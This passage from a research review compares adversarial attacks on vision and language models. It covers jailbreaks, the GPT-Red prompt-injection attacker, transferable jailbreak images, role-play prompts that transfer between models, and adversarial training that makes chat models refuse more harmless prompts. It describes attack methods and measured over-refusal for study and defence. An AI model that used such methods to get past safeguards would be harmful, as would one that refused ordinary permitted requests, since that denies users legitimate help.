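Researchers disagree about whether such limits are worth having. Jain and colleagues consider the focus on small, strictly defined perturbations outdated, because a real attacker would switch to another kind of change. Boreiko and colleagues credit the shared limit on pixel changes with much of the progress in vision. In their 2019 guide to evaluation, Carlini and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that passing a bounded test doesn't make a system safe in the real world, but failing one almost certainly means that it is unsafe there too. This argument is good for pixel limits but weaker for perplexity limits, because a fluent request for something harmful falls within a perplexity limit and may be the more realistic threat.

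The 2019 guide and Jain and colleagues also disagree about secrecy. The guide follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a defence should work even when the attacker knows how it works. Only small, replaceable secrets such as a key are acceptable. Jain and colleagues consider this too strict for many purposes, and note that commercial systems, including Apple's Face ID, get much of their security from hidden weights. Hiding the weights may be a reasonable defence for a company running a chatbot, but it makes it harder to tell whether text models are more robust than image models, since an attack may fail because the attacker lacks information and not because the model is strong.

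### Has the problem become harder?

The field spent a decade trying to defend vision models against small changes to pixels, a problem with clear rules, and did not solve it. In a 2026 position paper, Rando and colleagues argue that the problems it now studies are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Attacks on language models are hard to define for reasons besides the missing limit on prompts. If any input that leads to harmful text counts as an attack, then so does asking the model to repeat a harmful passage, which reveals nothing new. The attacker may also be allowed to change the model. This would make no sense for an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain one can make it wrong. But when a language model's weights are public, fine-tuning away its refusals is a realistic way to get harmful answers, so researchers study it.

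Vision researchers developed *certified* defences, which come with a proof that no change to the input within a set size limit can alter the label. Such a proof needs a precise definition of failure and a limited set of inputs, and jailbreaks have neither. Defenders of language models instead train against known attacks, add filters or scramble the input, but they cannot say how much security they have gained.

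Automated attacks outperformed people on images, but Rando and colleagues say that on language models "manual attacks still outperform automated methods at finding worst-case inputs." If so, a defender can't rely on automated attacks to find the worst inputs. As evidence, they cite *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* (Li and colleagues, 2024), in which human testers broke defences more than 70% of the time, though the reported success rates for automated attacks on those defences were below 10%. The people could hold a conversation over several turns while the automated attacks had one message, so some of the advantage may come from the extra turns.

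Evaluation is harder because the judge is usually another language model. A defence built around a filter that resembles the judge can get a near-perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also concludes that such judges don't measure robustness reliably. A model that refuses everything would also score perfectly despite being useless, and there is no single test of usefulness to weigh against its safety score. Companies also update their models without notice, so researchers can't repeat earlier experiments.

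### Replies to the pessimists

Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. The first is that the field has stopped working on toy problems. On this view, researchers could define an easy version of jailbreaking, such as one that limits attackers to a short prefix, but have chosen to face real attackers. That would explain the messiness without implying that anything had got worse. Progress would still be hard to measure, though, and Rando and colleagues want researchers to state whether each paper is about practical security or scientific understanding. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems.

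Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context, whereas an image classifier must output "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat. Some defenders therefore look for a pattern in the model's representations that signals a forbidden answer. Critics reply that an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent questions, and that vision researchers also tried to detect attacks from representations, but newer attacks defeated their detectors. The first objection is stronger, because the second depends on whether the history of vision applies to language models, which is the question in dispute.

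Others think that layers of filters and monitoring, kept partly secret, may reduce failures enough. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but say it also keeps outsiders from testing the system properly. Many people also say that progress is visible already because newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that the worst case has barely improved and that most models still produce harmful text under attack.

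*AdversariaLLM* (2025) responds to calls for more consistent testing, such as the one from Schwinn and colleagues. It combines 12 attack algorithms and 13 judges in one toolbox, and warns researchers when their settings differ from those of earlier work. This makes results easier to compare, though the judges are still as fallible as before.

The strongest challenge is to the claim that humans are better attackers than automated methods. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model trained to attack other models by *prompt injection*, in which a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. On a copy of a public contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human testers. The technical paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), reports that GPT-5.5, without the special training,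 roughly matched the humans when it had to submit a single attack, and did better when it could first try attacks out on the target. Repeated testing may therefore account for some of GPT-Red's lead.

This result overturns the claim about human attackers for at least one important kind of attack, but it fits the rest of the argument quite well. Rando and colleagues had noted that a prompt injection often has a clear goal, such as getting an email sent. The automated attacker has outperformed humans where success is easy to check, while "harmful" answers are still hard to score. GPT-Red also gets around the problem of discrete tokens by writing text, observing the response and revising, a method with no close parallel in the early image attacks.

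### What carried over

The vulnerability carried over from vision models to language models, which can still be made to comply with harmful requests they were trained to refuse. When text attacks failed in 2023, it was mostly because the attacks were weak. Attacks were at first harder to find for text than for images, and whether they still are depends on the attacker's methods. Gradient search remains far less efficient on tokens than on pixels, as the explanation based on the form of the input predicts. But this protects a model only against attackers who have no better method, and better methods keep appearing. In *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), AI agents designed new attack algorithms that beat more than 30 earlier methods, and the best of them succeeded every time against a model trained to resist prompt injection.

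Researchers have overrated defences for language models, as they did for vision models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports tests of 12 recent language-model defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The 2019 guide had already warned vision researchers that testing a defence only against existing attacks shows very little about how strong it is.

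The same caution applies to OpenAI's latest figures. After training on attacks from GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are those that arrive in the user's own message. One class of attack that had succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 now succeeds less than 10% of the time. These improvements are large, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities. But GPT-Red's own training ended before GPT-5.6 was trained to resist it. GPT-Red can revise an attack during a test, but it has not been trained to exploit the new model's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved". A harder test would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6.

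## Does adversarial training cost ordinary accuracy?

Adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked inputs, is the best-established defence for image classifiers, but it makes them less accurate on ordinary images. Text classifiers trained in a similar way have often become more accurate on ordinary text, which is one of the clearest reversals between the two fields. In chat models, adversarial training has again hurt ordinary performance, leading to worse answers and needless refusals.

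### The objective and its price on images

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search for the worst change η, within a budget ε, inside the training objective. In the notation used so far, the version that Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, give is

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + η, y) subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε ]

The part in square brackets is the attack, the highest loss that any permitted change can cause on image x with label y. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average of this loss over the training data. In practice, a program takes a few gradient steps on the pixels of a batch of images, then one step on the weights, and repeats. With ε = 0, this is ordinary training.

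*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives typical figures for CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, a network classified 95.2% of ordinary test images correctly but only 3.5% of attacked ones. Adversarial training raised its accuracy on attacked images to 45.8% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images to 87.3%. Zhou and Pei report that newer versions of the method still lower ordinary accuracy considerably.

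Raghunathan and colleagues concluded that the adversarially trained network lost ordinary accuracy because it needed more data. It classified every training image correctly, attacked or not, and did badly only on new images. Its training results also count against others' suggestion that networks are too simple to be both accurate and robust. A third explanation is that accuracy and robustness conflict, because no network can do well on both tests if an attacker may change an image enough to change its correct label. Raghunathan and colleagues reject this for the usual pixel budgets, since a change nobody can see does not change the correct label.

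They built a small regression problem to show how this can happen. The correct function is a staircase, flat around each whole number and one unit higher at the next. Nearly all the data lie exactly on whole numbers, where a straight line fits perfectly. With 40 examples, ordinary training finds roughly that line and does well. Adversarial training also requires the same answer slightly to either side of each example, so the fitted function must have steps, and it is inaccurate where there are no examples. With 25,000 examples, the data cover every step, and adversarial training does better than ordinary training.

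Extra unlabelled data removed most of the loss of accuracy in this problem. An ordinary model guessed the missing labels, and adversarial training then used them. On CIFAR-10, the loss also shrank as the training set grew. Even in vision, adversarial training does not always reduce ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it improved accuracy, most of all when there were few examples. It also helps when Raghunathan and colleagues flatten their staircase completely, because the robust function is then also the simplest one and the extra constraint helps training find it.

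Zhou and Pei add that adversarial training may fail to learn some useful features. Suppose that two features identify a class, and most of its images show both. Once a network has learned the first, learning the second helps it classify images that show only the second. But a newly learned feature is still easy to attack, and on images that show both, it can give the attacker another feature to exploit. In their idealised model, learning the second feature always helps in ordinary training, but it can raise the loss under attack, in which case adversarial training leaves it unlearned.

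### Perturbing embeddings

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, got the opposite result on text. They attacked the embeddings instead of the words, so they could use the same gradient steps as on images. Their algorithm, ALUM, minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + α · max L(f(x + η), f(x)) subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is now the embedded text and f(x) is the model's prediction. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how far the worst small shift can move the prediction from the one for unaltered text, and α sets its weight. The correct label y is missing from the second term because labels in pretraining are unreliable. When BERT fills in a gap, several words may fit equally well.

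The researchers used ALUM, an adversarial training method, for the second half of BERT's pretraining and then fine-tuned the model normally. Because adversarial steps take about 1.5 times as long as ordinary ones, they compared it with an ordinary BERT trained for about the same total time. The ALUM model scored higher on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test (90.8 against 89.6), and on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another (85.8% against 85.0%). It also scored higher on two harder tests, a version of SQuAD with distracting sentences added (60.4 against 56.2) and ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool models (50.1% against 47.8%).

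The result for RoBERTa, a model like BERT with much more pretraining, is more impressive. Further ordinary pretraining barely raised the large version's accuracy on MNLI, from 90.2% to 90.3%. Further pretraining with ALUM raised it to 90.9%, and accuracy on ANLI rose from 49.7% to 57.0%.

The gains in ordinary accuracy are solid, but the evidence on robustness is weaker because Liu and colleagues tested on fixed collections of difficult examples, and nobody searched for new attacks against the trained model. Vision researchers learned not to trust a defence tested only on fixed examples.

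### Swapping words

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) presents A2T, a method that attacks the words themselves. It uses the gradient to rank the words in a text by importance, then replaces them one at a time with near-synonyms until the model makes a mistake. It rejects any replacement that changes the part of speech or that a second model scores as too different in meaning. Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets, adding attacked copies of about a fifth of the training examples in each round.

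A2T beat ordinary training on standard accuracy in six of the eight cases. The gains were at most about half a point. BERT, for example, rose from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB film reviews. The two losses, of 0.1 and 0.4 points, were both on SNLI, a sentence-pair dataset. On IMDB, the success rate of A2T's own attack on BERT fell from 42.9% to 12.7%. The success rate of TextFooler, an attack not used in the training, fell from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB, but only from 91.6% to 90.6% on MR, a smaller set of film reviews.

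A variant of A2T chose replacement words using a masked language model, which suggests words that fit a gap. Training with this variant lowered standard accuracy in all eight cases, by up to three points. Yoo and Qi think this happened because a word can fit the gap but change the meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good". The altered text keeps its original label, so the model trains on a wrong answer. Raghunathan and colleagues ruled out this conflict of goals for images, where a change can be too small to see.

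Wrong labels can't explain every loss, though. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, trained older text networks, without transformer pretraining, on examples with synonyms swapped in. Ordinary accuracy gradually fell on IMDB film reviews, as it does in vision, but not on news articles. Human readers' accuracy fell more on the altered news, from 90% to 81%, than on the altered reviews, from 92% to 90%. If altered meanings were causing the loss, ordinary accuracy should have fallen more on the news articles. The amount of training data is a better candidate, since there were 120,000 news articles and only 25,000 reviews. The two sets also differ in length and number of classes, so this is only a guess.

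### A direct comparison

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared several methods on BERT under the same conditions. The table gives ordinary accuracy and the average success rate of four word-swapping attacks. BERT-Attack is another way of choosing replacement words. Back-translation uses no attack and adds copies of the training texts that have been translated into another language and back.

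| Training of BERT | IMDB: accuracy | IMDB: attacks succeed | MR: accuracy | MR: attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 63.8% | 85.27% | 62.0% |
| Word swaps (A2T) | 92.59% | 59.5% | 83.58% | 56.1% |
| Word swaps (BERT-Attack) | 92.63% | 52.6% | 84.61% | 56.1% |
| Embedding shifts | 93.80% | 66.2% | 86.59% | 60.5% |
| Back-translation | 93.44% | 41.6% | 84.96% | 56.5% |

Training with embedding shifts gave the best accuracy but barely improved robustness. On IMDB, it made the model slightly easier to attack than ordinary BERT. Training with word swaps made the model more robust but less accurate, a smaller version of the trade-off seen in vision models. Back-translation did best against attacks on IMDB with almost no loss of accuracy, so simply adding more varied data may account for part of what adversarial training achieves.

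Altinisik and colleagues found that A2T lowered accuracy on the same two datasets where Yoo and Qi had found that it helped. They suggest that swapping words sometimes changes the meaning, which is also how Yoo and Qi explain the results of their weaker variant. That doesn't explain why the two groups got different results with the same method. On MR, Yoo and Qi used about 1,000 test reviews, few enough for chance to move accuracy by a point. IMDB has 25,000, so the chance selection of test reviews is a poor explanation there. The effect of word swaps on ordinary accuracy is probably small and sensitive to the details of training.

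### Why did the cost disappear?

Embedding shifts may work as *regularisation*, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting accidents of its training data. The comparison on BERT supports this, because the shifts improved accuracy without stopping real attacks. The shifts were also tiny, with ALUM changing each number in an embedding by at most 0.00001. If so, much of the apparent reversal arises because "adversarial training" refers to both a strong defence on images and a mild regulariser on text. Altinisik and colleagues also attribute the gain to neurons that had become more specialised in parts of speech, but their evidence is mixed. The share of matching words rose from 13% to 60% for adjectives but fell from 100% to zero for past-tense verbs.

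One of the two hypotheses Liu and colleagues offered is that shifted embeddings stay closer to natural data than altered inputs do. They did not test it, and it is unclear what "natural" would mean for a shifted embedding that corresponds to no word.

The other possibility is that pretraining removes the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy, since most work on the trade-off concerned networks trained only on labelled data. This fits the staircase problem, where unlabelled data removed most of the loss of accuracy. But BERT was already pretrained and still lost accuracy when Altinisik and colleagues trained it on word swaps. And when Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika pretrained an image network before adversarial training, pretraining raised its robust accuracy but left its ordinary accuracy at about 87%. They pretrained on labelled photographs, so unlabelled images might still do better.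 Pretraining may reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't reliably prevent it.

The training objectives differ too. ALUM, A2T and the embedding method in the table add an adversarial term to the ordinary loss, while the objective used on images replaces that loss. This can't be the whole explanation either, because TRADES, a vision method, also keeps the ordinary loss and adds a smoothness term much like ALUM's, yet it still lowers ordinary accuracy.

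### The cost returns in chat models

A chatbot should refuse harmful requests and answer all others. Adversarial training can worsen its answers or make it refuse harmless requests.

Jain and colleagues ran into both problems in 2023. A single text attack could take hours to compute, so they trained on harmful prompts that people had written, paired with refusals. A model trained only on these pairs soon refused everything. When they mixed the pairs into ordinary instructions at a rate of one in five, the model's score on AlpacaEval, which rates answers to ordinary requests, fell from 48.5% to 45.0%, and the machine-made attack still succeeded 96% of the time. They also tried training the model away from harmful answers, but it ended up repeating a single token for almost any prompt. These experiments show how easily such training goes wrong, but not how much accuracy is lost for a gain in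 robustness, because the model never became more robust.

More recent methods do make chat models robust, and they do it by attacking embeddings. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, describe the usual objective. For a harmful request x, let y be a harmful answer, s a safe one, and η* the embedding shift that makes y most likely. Training minimises the average of

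−α · log [ p(s | x + η*) / p(y | x + η*) ]

plus the ordinary loss on harmless conversations. The first part makes the safe answer more likely than the harmful one even under the worst shift.

Fu and Wang tested this on six chat models. The success rate of the attack that Jain and colleagues had used fell from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna and from 74.6% to 7.4% on Mistral. But the models' answers also got worse, as measured by how often a judge preferred them to those of an older OpenAI model. Vicuna's rate fell from 76.9% to 36.7% and Mistral's from 91.0% to 15.8%. Qwen2.5 had the smallest drop, from 91.1% to 77.1%.

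This weakens the idea that embedding shifts are inherently harmless. Fu and Wang allowed shifts of length 0.05 per token, compared with 0.003 in Altinisik and colleagues' experiments. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because embedding scales differ between models and the training goals were also different. Still, we would expect this pattern if small shifts regularise a model while large ones make it more resistant to attacks but lower its ordinary accuracy.

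Fu and Wang also offer a theory of why training on embeddings protects against changes to the prompt. They study a much simplified transformer that solves regression problems from N examples in its prompt, of which an attacker can change M by up to ρ each. Its error under attack is at most a constant plus a term proportional to

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

where ε is the size of the embedding shifts in training, and the σᵢ, the singular values of the embedding matrix, say how much it stretches its inputs in each direction. A larger ε lowers the limit. But the inputs in this model are continuous, so the theory leaves out the discreteness that makes real text different, and it gives no limit on the loss of ordinary performance.

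Based on the formula, Fu and Wang added a penalty for very unequal singular values. With the penalty, Vicuna's preference rate recovered to 65.1%, though attacks succeeded slightly more often. Mistral's rose only to 29.1%, and Llama-3.1's fell further, from 45.7% to 29.7%. Fu and Wang also cut α from 0.5 to 0.1 at the same time, which puts less weight on safety. That change may explain Vicuna's recovery just as well as the penalty does, especially since results changed little when they varied the penalty's strength.

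### Needless refusals

*Latent* adversarial training shifts the representations inside the model instead of the embeddings. The usual version finds a shift that makes the model write one particular harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite the shift. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that this prepares a model for too few kinds of attack. They look for many shifts at once, choosing those that change a later layer strongly and in different directions. They also penalise any departure from the original model's predictions on harmless prompts.

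They measured refusals on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table compares the usual method and theirs with distributional adversarial training, which comes from *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026).

| Harmless prompts refused | Original model | One harmful target | Distributional | Many shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6% | 21.5% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
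| Llama-3-8B | 10.0% | 38.4% | 27.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

Every method made every model refuse more. On Llama-3, the newest method added about a third as many refusals as the usual method, but it still roughly doubled the model's original refusal rate. The newest method's true effect on refusals may be larger, because Chen and colleagues trained on other prompts from the same benchmark.

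General ability fell much less. With the usual method, Llama-3's average score on tests of science, mathematics and truthfulness fell from 63.9% to 61.9%, and Qwen2.5's from 79.4% to 75.1%. With the new method, the scores fell to 63.1% and 76.8%. In tests of answer quality, all the trained models stayed within four points of the originals, a far smaller loss than Fu and Wang found, even on the same Qwen model. The two groups used different training methods and measured quality differently. One possible reason for the gap is that Chen and colleagues kept the model close to its earlier answers, while Fu and Wang trained it on a separate collection of conversations.

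The best evidence that a chat model can undergo adversarial training without losing accuracy is GPT-5.6 Sol, which kept its ordinary capabilities after OpenAI trained it on GPT-Red's prompt injections. The task may help, because the right response to a prompt injection is to ignore it and finish the user's job. This training therefore rewards useful work, whereas training against jailbreaks rewards refusal. Researchers could check this explanation by training one copy of a model against each kind of attack and comparing how often the copies refuse harmless requests.

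## Do attacks made on one model work on another?

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can build an attack on a public model (the source) and try it on the hidden one (the target). These *transfer attacks* work well between image classifiers, and they can also work between language models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used public models to build strings of text that jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

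Two studies found that adversarial pictures mostly do not transfer between vision-language models. The most developed explanation is that transfer depends on where an attack enters the system, and that a picture enters a vision-language model by a route specific to that model.

### Pictures that worked on only one model

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models with public weights. Most consisted of a vision encoder and a language model, linked by a small network called a connector. The encoders and language models came in many combinations, so the researchers could check whether an attack transferred better between models that shared a part.

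Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a single picture that would make a model answer any harmful request, and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and useful the answers were. The picture always worked on the model it was built on, but had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or the same language model. The researchers then built pictures using eight models at once, a method that had improved transfer in earlier work. Each of these pictures worked on all eight models but on no others.

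The next test was easier because it used near-copies of the source model. With an adversarial picture, the source scored about 87.5%. Models with the same starting weights but some extra training data scored between 40% and 60%, up from about 15% without the attack. A version of the source trained for three times as long scored about 40%, not much above its normal 30%.

The attack failed completely on one near-copy of the source model. The source's connector and language model had trained together from the start, while the near-copy's connector had first trained alone. A picture made to attack eight close relatives of a target at once usually worked almost perfectly on the target, but it still failed when the target was this near-copy. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that how a model feeds the encoder's output into its language model is critical to transfer. They did not claim that transferable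 pictures are impossible, and said they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

The second study, *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024), attacked a different kind of model, Chameleon, which Meta trained on pictures and text together from the beginning. Chameleon turns each picture into 1,024 tokens and reads them alongside the text tokens, without a connector. The table shows how often attacks built on the smaller Chameleon model, with 7 billion weights, worked on two other models, including LLaVA-1.6, which has the three-part design.

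| Attack built on Chameleon-7B | Success on Chameleon-30B | Success on LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Best picture | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Best text | 6.3% | 41.3% |

The LLaVA column is more informative, because Chameleon-30B refused nearly everything and the text attack barely worked on it either. The comparison is somewhat biased against picture attacks, though. Rando and colleagues had replaced Chameleon's picture tokenizer with a smooth approximation to get usable gradients. One type of picture succeeded on 70% of requests with the approximation but on none with the normal tokenizer, so it was unlikely to work on a different model. But a second type, which still succeeded on 47.5% of requests with the normal tokenizer, did not transfer either.

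### Changing the input and changing the representation

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* offers an explanation for classifiers, language models and vision-language models. It distinguishes attacks on the input, which has the same form for every model, from attacks on the representation, which differs between models.

The same internal change can affect two networks differently, even if they always give the same answer. Suppose two networks each compute the same two numbers from a picture. The first network stores them in one order and outputs the first number. The second stores them in reverse order and outputs the second. Any change to the picture therefore affects both outputs equally. But adding 5 to the first stored number in each network raises the first network's output by 5 and leaves the second's unchanged.

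The general argument replaces the reversed order with an invertible matrix Q. Let φ(x) be the first network's representation of the input x, a list of H numbers, and let w be the weights that turn this list into the output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the output weights Qᵀw. Its output is

f′(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

The two networks therefore give the same output on every input, including attacked ones. If an attacker changes x to x + η, then f′(x + η) = f(x + η), so the attack does the same harm to both networks.

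Now let the attacker add a list of numbers δ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ. The second network's changes by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

These are generally different. For a change of length ε, the strongest attack on the first network points along w, so δ = εw/‖w‖. It moves the first output by ε‖w‖ and the second by ε(w · Qw)/‖w‖. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the attack that survives the transfer:

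R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

If Q is a rotation, it doesn't change the length of w, and R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. R is 1 if w and Qw point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if the attack pushes the second network in the wrong direction.

Two networks that learned separately have no reason to arrange their representations in the same orientation, so the argument treats Q as a random rotation. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. R then averages zero, and its typical size is

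average of |R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

With H = 4,096, the size of the representations in Llama 3 8B, this is about 0.012, so the attack has about 1.2% of its effect on the second network, and half the time that effect is in the wrong direction. The chance that the attack keeps at least a tenth of its effect is less than three in a billion.

### The same split among image classifiers

If the explanation is right, attacks on image classifiers should also fail to transfer when they change a network's internal representation instead of the pixels. The researchers tested this with ten ResNet18 networks, a small convolutional design, trained on CIFAR-10. They first found a single change to the pixels that fooled one network on many pictures. It worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other networks. They then found a change to the numbers at a hidden layer that was just as successful on the network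 it was made for but had almost no effect on the others, although all ten had the same architecture. They also report that representation attacks fail to transfer between ImageNet classifiers.

This is the best evidence for the account, because the two attacks share the same type of data, task and architecture, and differ only in where they enter the model. If using images caused the failure, both attacks would have failed.

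The results on language models are similar but less consistent. Attacks on the embeddings rarely transferred between independently developed models, and they were unstable, sometimes failing even on the source model. The attacks that worked usually transferred between versions of one model fine-tuned on different data. These versions had representations that pointed in nearly the same directions, with an average cosine above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. In vision-language models, text attacks transferred, but picture attacks did not until the representations were aligned.

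### Is a picture an input or a representation?

One objection is that a picture is raw data to a vision-language model, just as it is to a classifier. By the algebra above, an adversarial picture would harm two vision-language models equally if they computed the same function. Schaeffer and colleagues saw attacks fail to transfer, so the models must compute different functions on these pictures, and the proof does not cover that case.

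*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that pictures in effect act as representation attacks. Models largely share a tokenizer for text, but each connector translates pictures into embeddings in its own way, so the same adversarial picture becomes unrelated embeddings in different models. The result from the near-copy whose connector was first trained alone supports this explanation, but the explanation is analogous to the proof and doesn't follow from it. The proof also assumes that the output is a weighted sum of the representation and that networks differ only by a rotation. Language models process the embeddings through many more nonlinear layers, and real networks differ by more than a rotation.

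Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that an attacker has far more possible pictures than texts to choose from. A text attack of 20 tokens has about 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. For the pictures they used, the number of versions has nearly two million digits. Among that many, an optimiser can find one that exploits quirks of the source model, or of eight source models at once, without exploiting any weakness they share with other models. This would explain why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one.

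The number of options can't be the whole reason, though. An attack on an ordinary ImageNet classifier can change each of about 150,000 values by up to 8 brightness steps in either direction. Such attacks still transfer, even though the number of possible changes has about 185,000 digits.

The connector account does not easily explain Chameleon, which has no connector. Its two sizes may still represent picture tokens differently, but nobody has shown that this is why the attacks failed. More recent models are also harder to sort into the two designs. In *FusionAudit*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 18 open models by how deeply they mix pictures with text. Only four had the older design with a loosely attached encoder. In seven, information from the picture entered at several layers or shared the language model's layers from the start. Attacks on pictures, including text added to them,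 overturned an average of 97% of the older models' correct answers and 76% of the most integrated models'. Zhang and colleagues caution that these groups also differ in family, size and training data. They built the pixel attacks separately on each model they tested, so the figures do not show whether an attack made on one integrated model would work on another.

### Pictures that do transfer

Picture attacks have improved since the two failures. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one model, Qwen2-VL, to build a single picture, then tried it on five others from several families. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the picture succeeded 73% of the time on the source model and 52% on the others. An older attack that combined a picture with adversarial text succeeded 70% of the time on the source model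 but only 5% on the others, about the same as making the requests without an attack.

Part of the improvement comes from the new attack's rewording of the request. On four of the other models, the rewording alone succeeded about a quarter of the time on average, mainly because a version of LLaVA complied with 91% of the reworded requests. Adding the picture raised the average to 58%. On three small commercial models, the attack succeeded on 32% of a milder set of requests, compared with 20% for plain requests.

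Cui and colleagues blame the earlier failures on overfitting, where the attack fits the source model too closely. When they removed the constraints meant to prevent this, the attack's success rate on another benchmark rose from 82% to 90% on the source model but fell from 72% to 52% on the other models. These results support the idea that giving an attack too much freedom hurts transfer. They also show that attack images can transfer between models with different connectors, which is unexpected under the connector account.

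The pictures that transferred had developed patterns resembling written text. Cui and colleagues suggest that many vision-language models recognise such patterns because they have learned to read text in pictures. If so, the attack transferred because it used patterns that the models had all learned to process in much the same way, even though their connectors were trained separately.

Attacks that only aim to make a model misread a picture seem to transfer more easily than jailbreaks. *X-Transfer Attacks*, by Huang, Erfani and colleagues, describes a single perturbation that works on various CLIP encoders and the vision-language models built on them. A likely reason is that every connector has learned to translate its encoder's usual output, so if an attack makes the encoder represent a dog as a car, any working connector will pass the mistake on. A jailbreak has to make the language model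 act against its training, which may depend on an unusual encoder output that only one connector translates in the required way.

*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks also transfer strongly between models that match pictures with captions, though often better in one direction than in the other. How well an attack transfers between two models can therefore depend on which one it was made on.

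### Text does not always transfer either

The contrast with text is less sharp than the original puzzle suggests. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested text attacks on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. Models taught to refuse using examples of good answers were easy to attack, while those taught using preferences between answers were very hard to attack, even when the researchers built the attack directly on them. A transfer may therefore fail simply because the target is robust. Outside language models, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, also describe poor transfer as common and attribute it to differences in models' decision boundaries and representations.

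Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a pattern in these inconsistent results. They tested 20 open language models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, sampled ten answers to each, and measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They also measured how similarly each of the 380 ordered pairs of models represented harmless prompts, using the nearest-neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues used to compare vision with language. No pair with very similar representations had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Training models to be more alike made attacks transfer better, so similarity appears to be a cause of transfer.

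The published version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), adds that prompts asking a model to play a character transfer far more often than prompts written in cipher. The suggested reason is that models represent natural language similarly but each handle ciphers in their own way.

A text prompt is an input, yet its transfer depends on representations, which seems to undermine the division between the two. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence in a much simpler setting. They trained small networks to sort synthetic data into more classes than the network had dimensions, so the directions for different classes had to overlap. Changing the evidence for one class then also changed the scores of others, and attacks exploited these side effects. As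 the networks' arrangements of directions became more alike, the transfer rate of input attacks rose from 5% to 98%.

The two accounts can both be true because two representations can have the same arrangement but different orientations. Rotating a whole representation changes its orientation, but not the angles between its directions or which items are nearest neighbours. Two networks could therefore match perfectly on the measures that matter to Angell and Stevinson, while an attack on one network's representation keeps only 1% of its effect on the other. Some independently developed language models scored as high as 0.99 on a similarity measure that ignores rotation, although their representations pointed in unrelated directions. An attack on the input seems to need only a similar arrangement, while an attack on the representation also needs the same orientation. Networks that learn the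 same task from similar data often end up with similar arrangements, but only a shared origin or deliberate alignment is likely to give them the same orientation.

### A conditional finding

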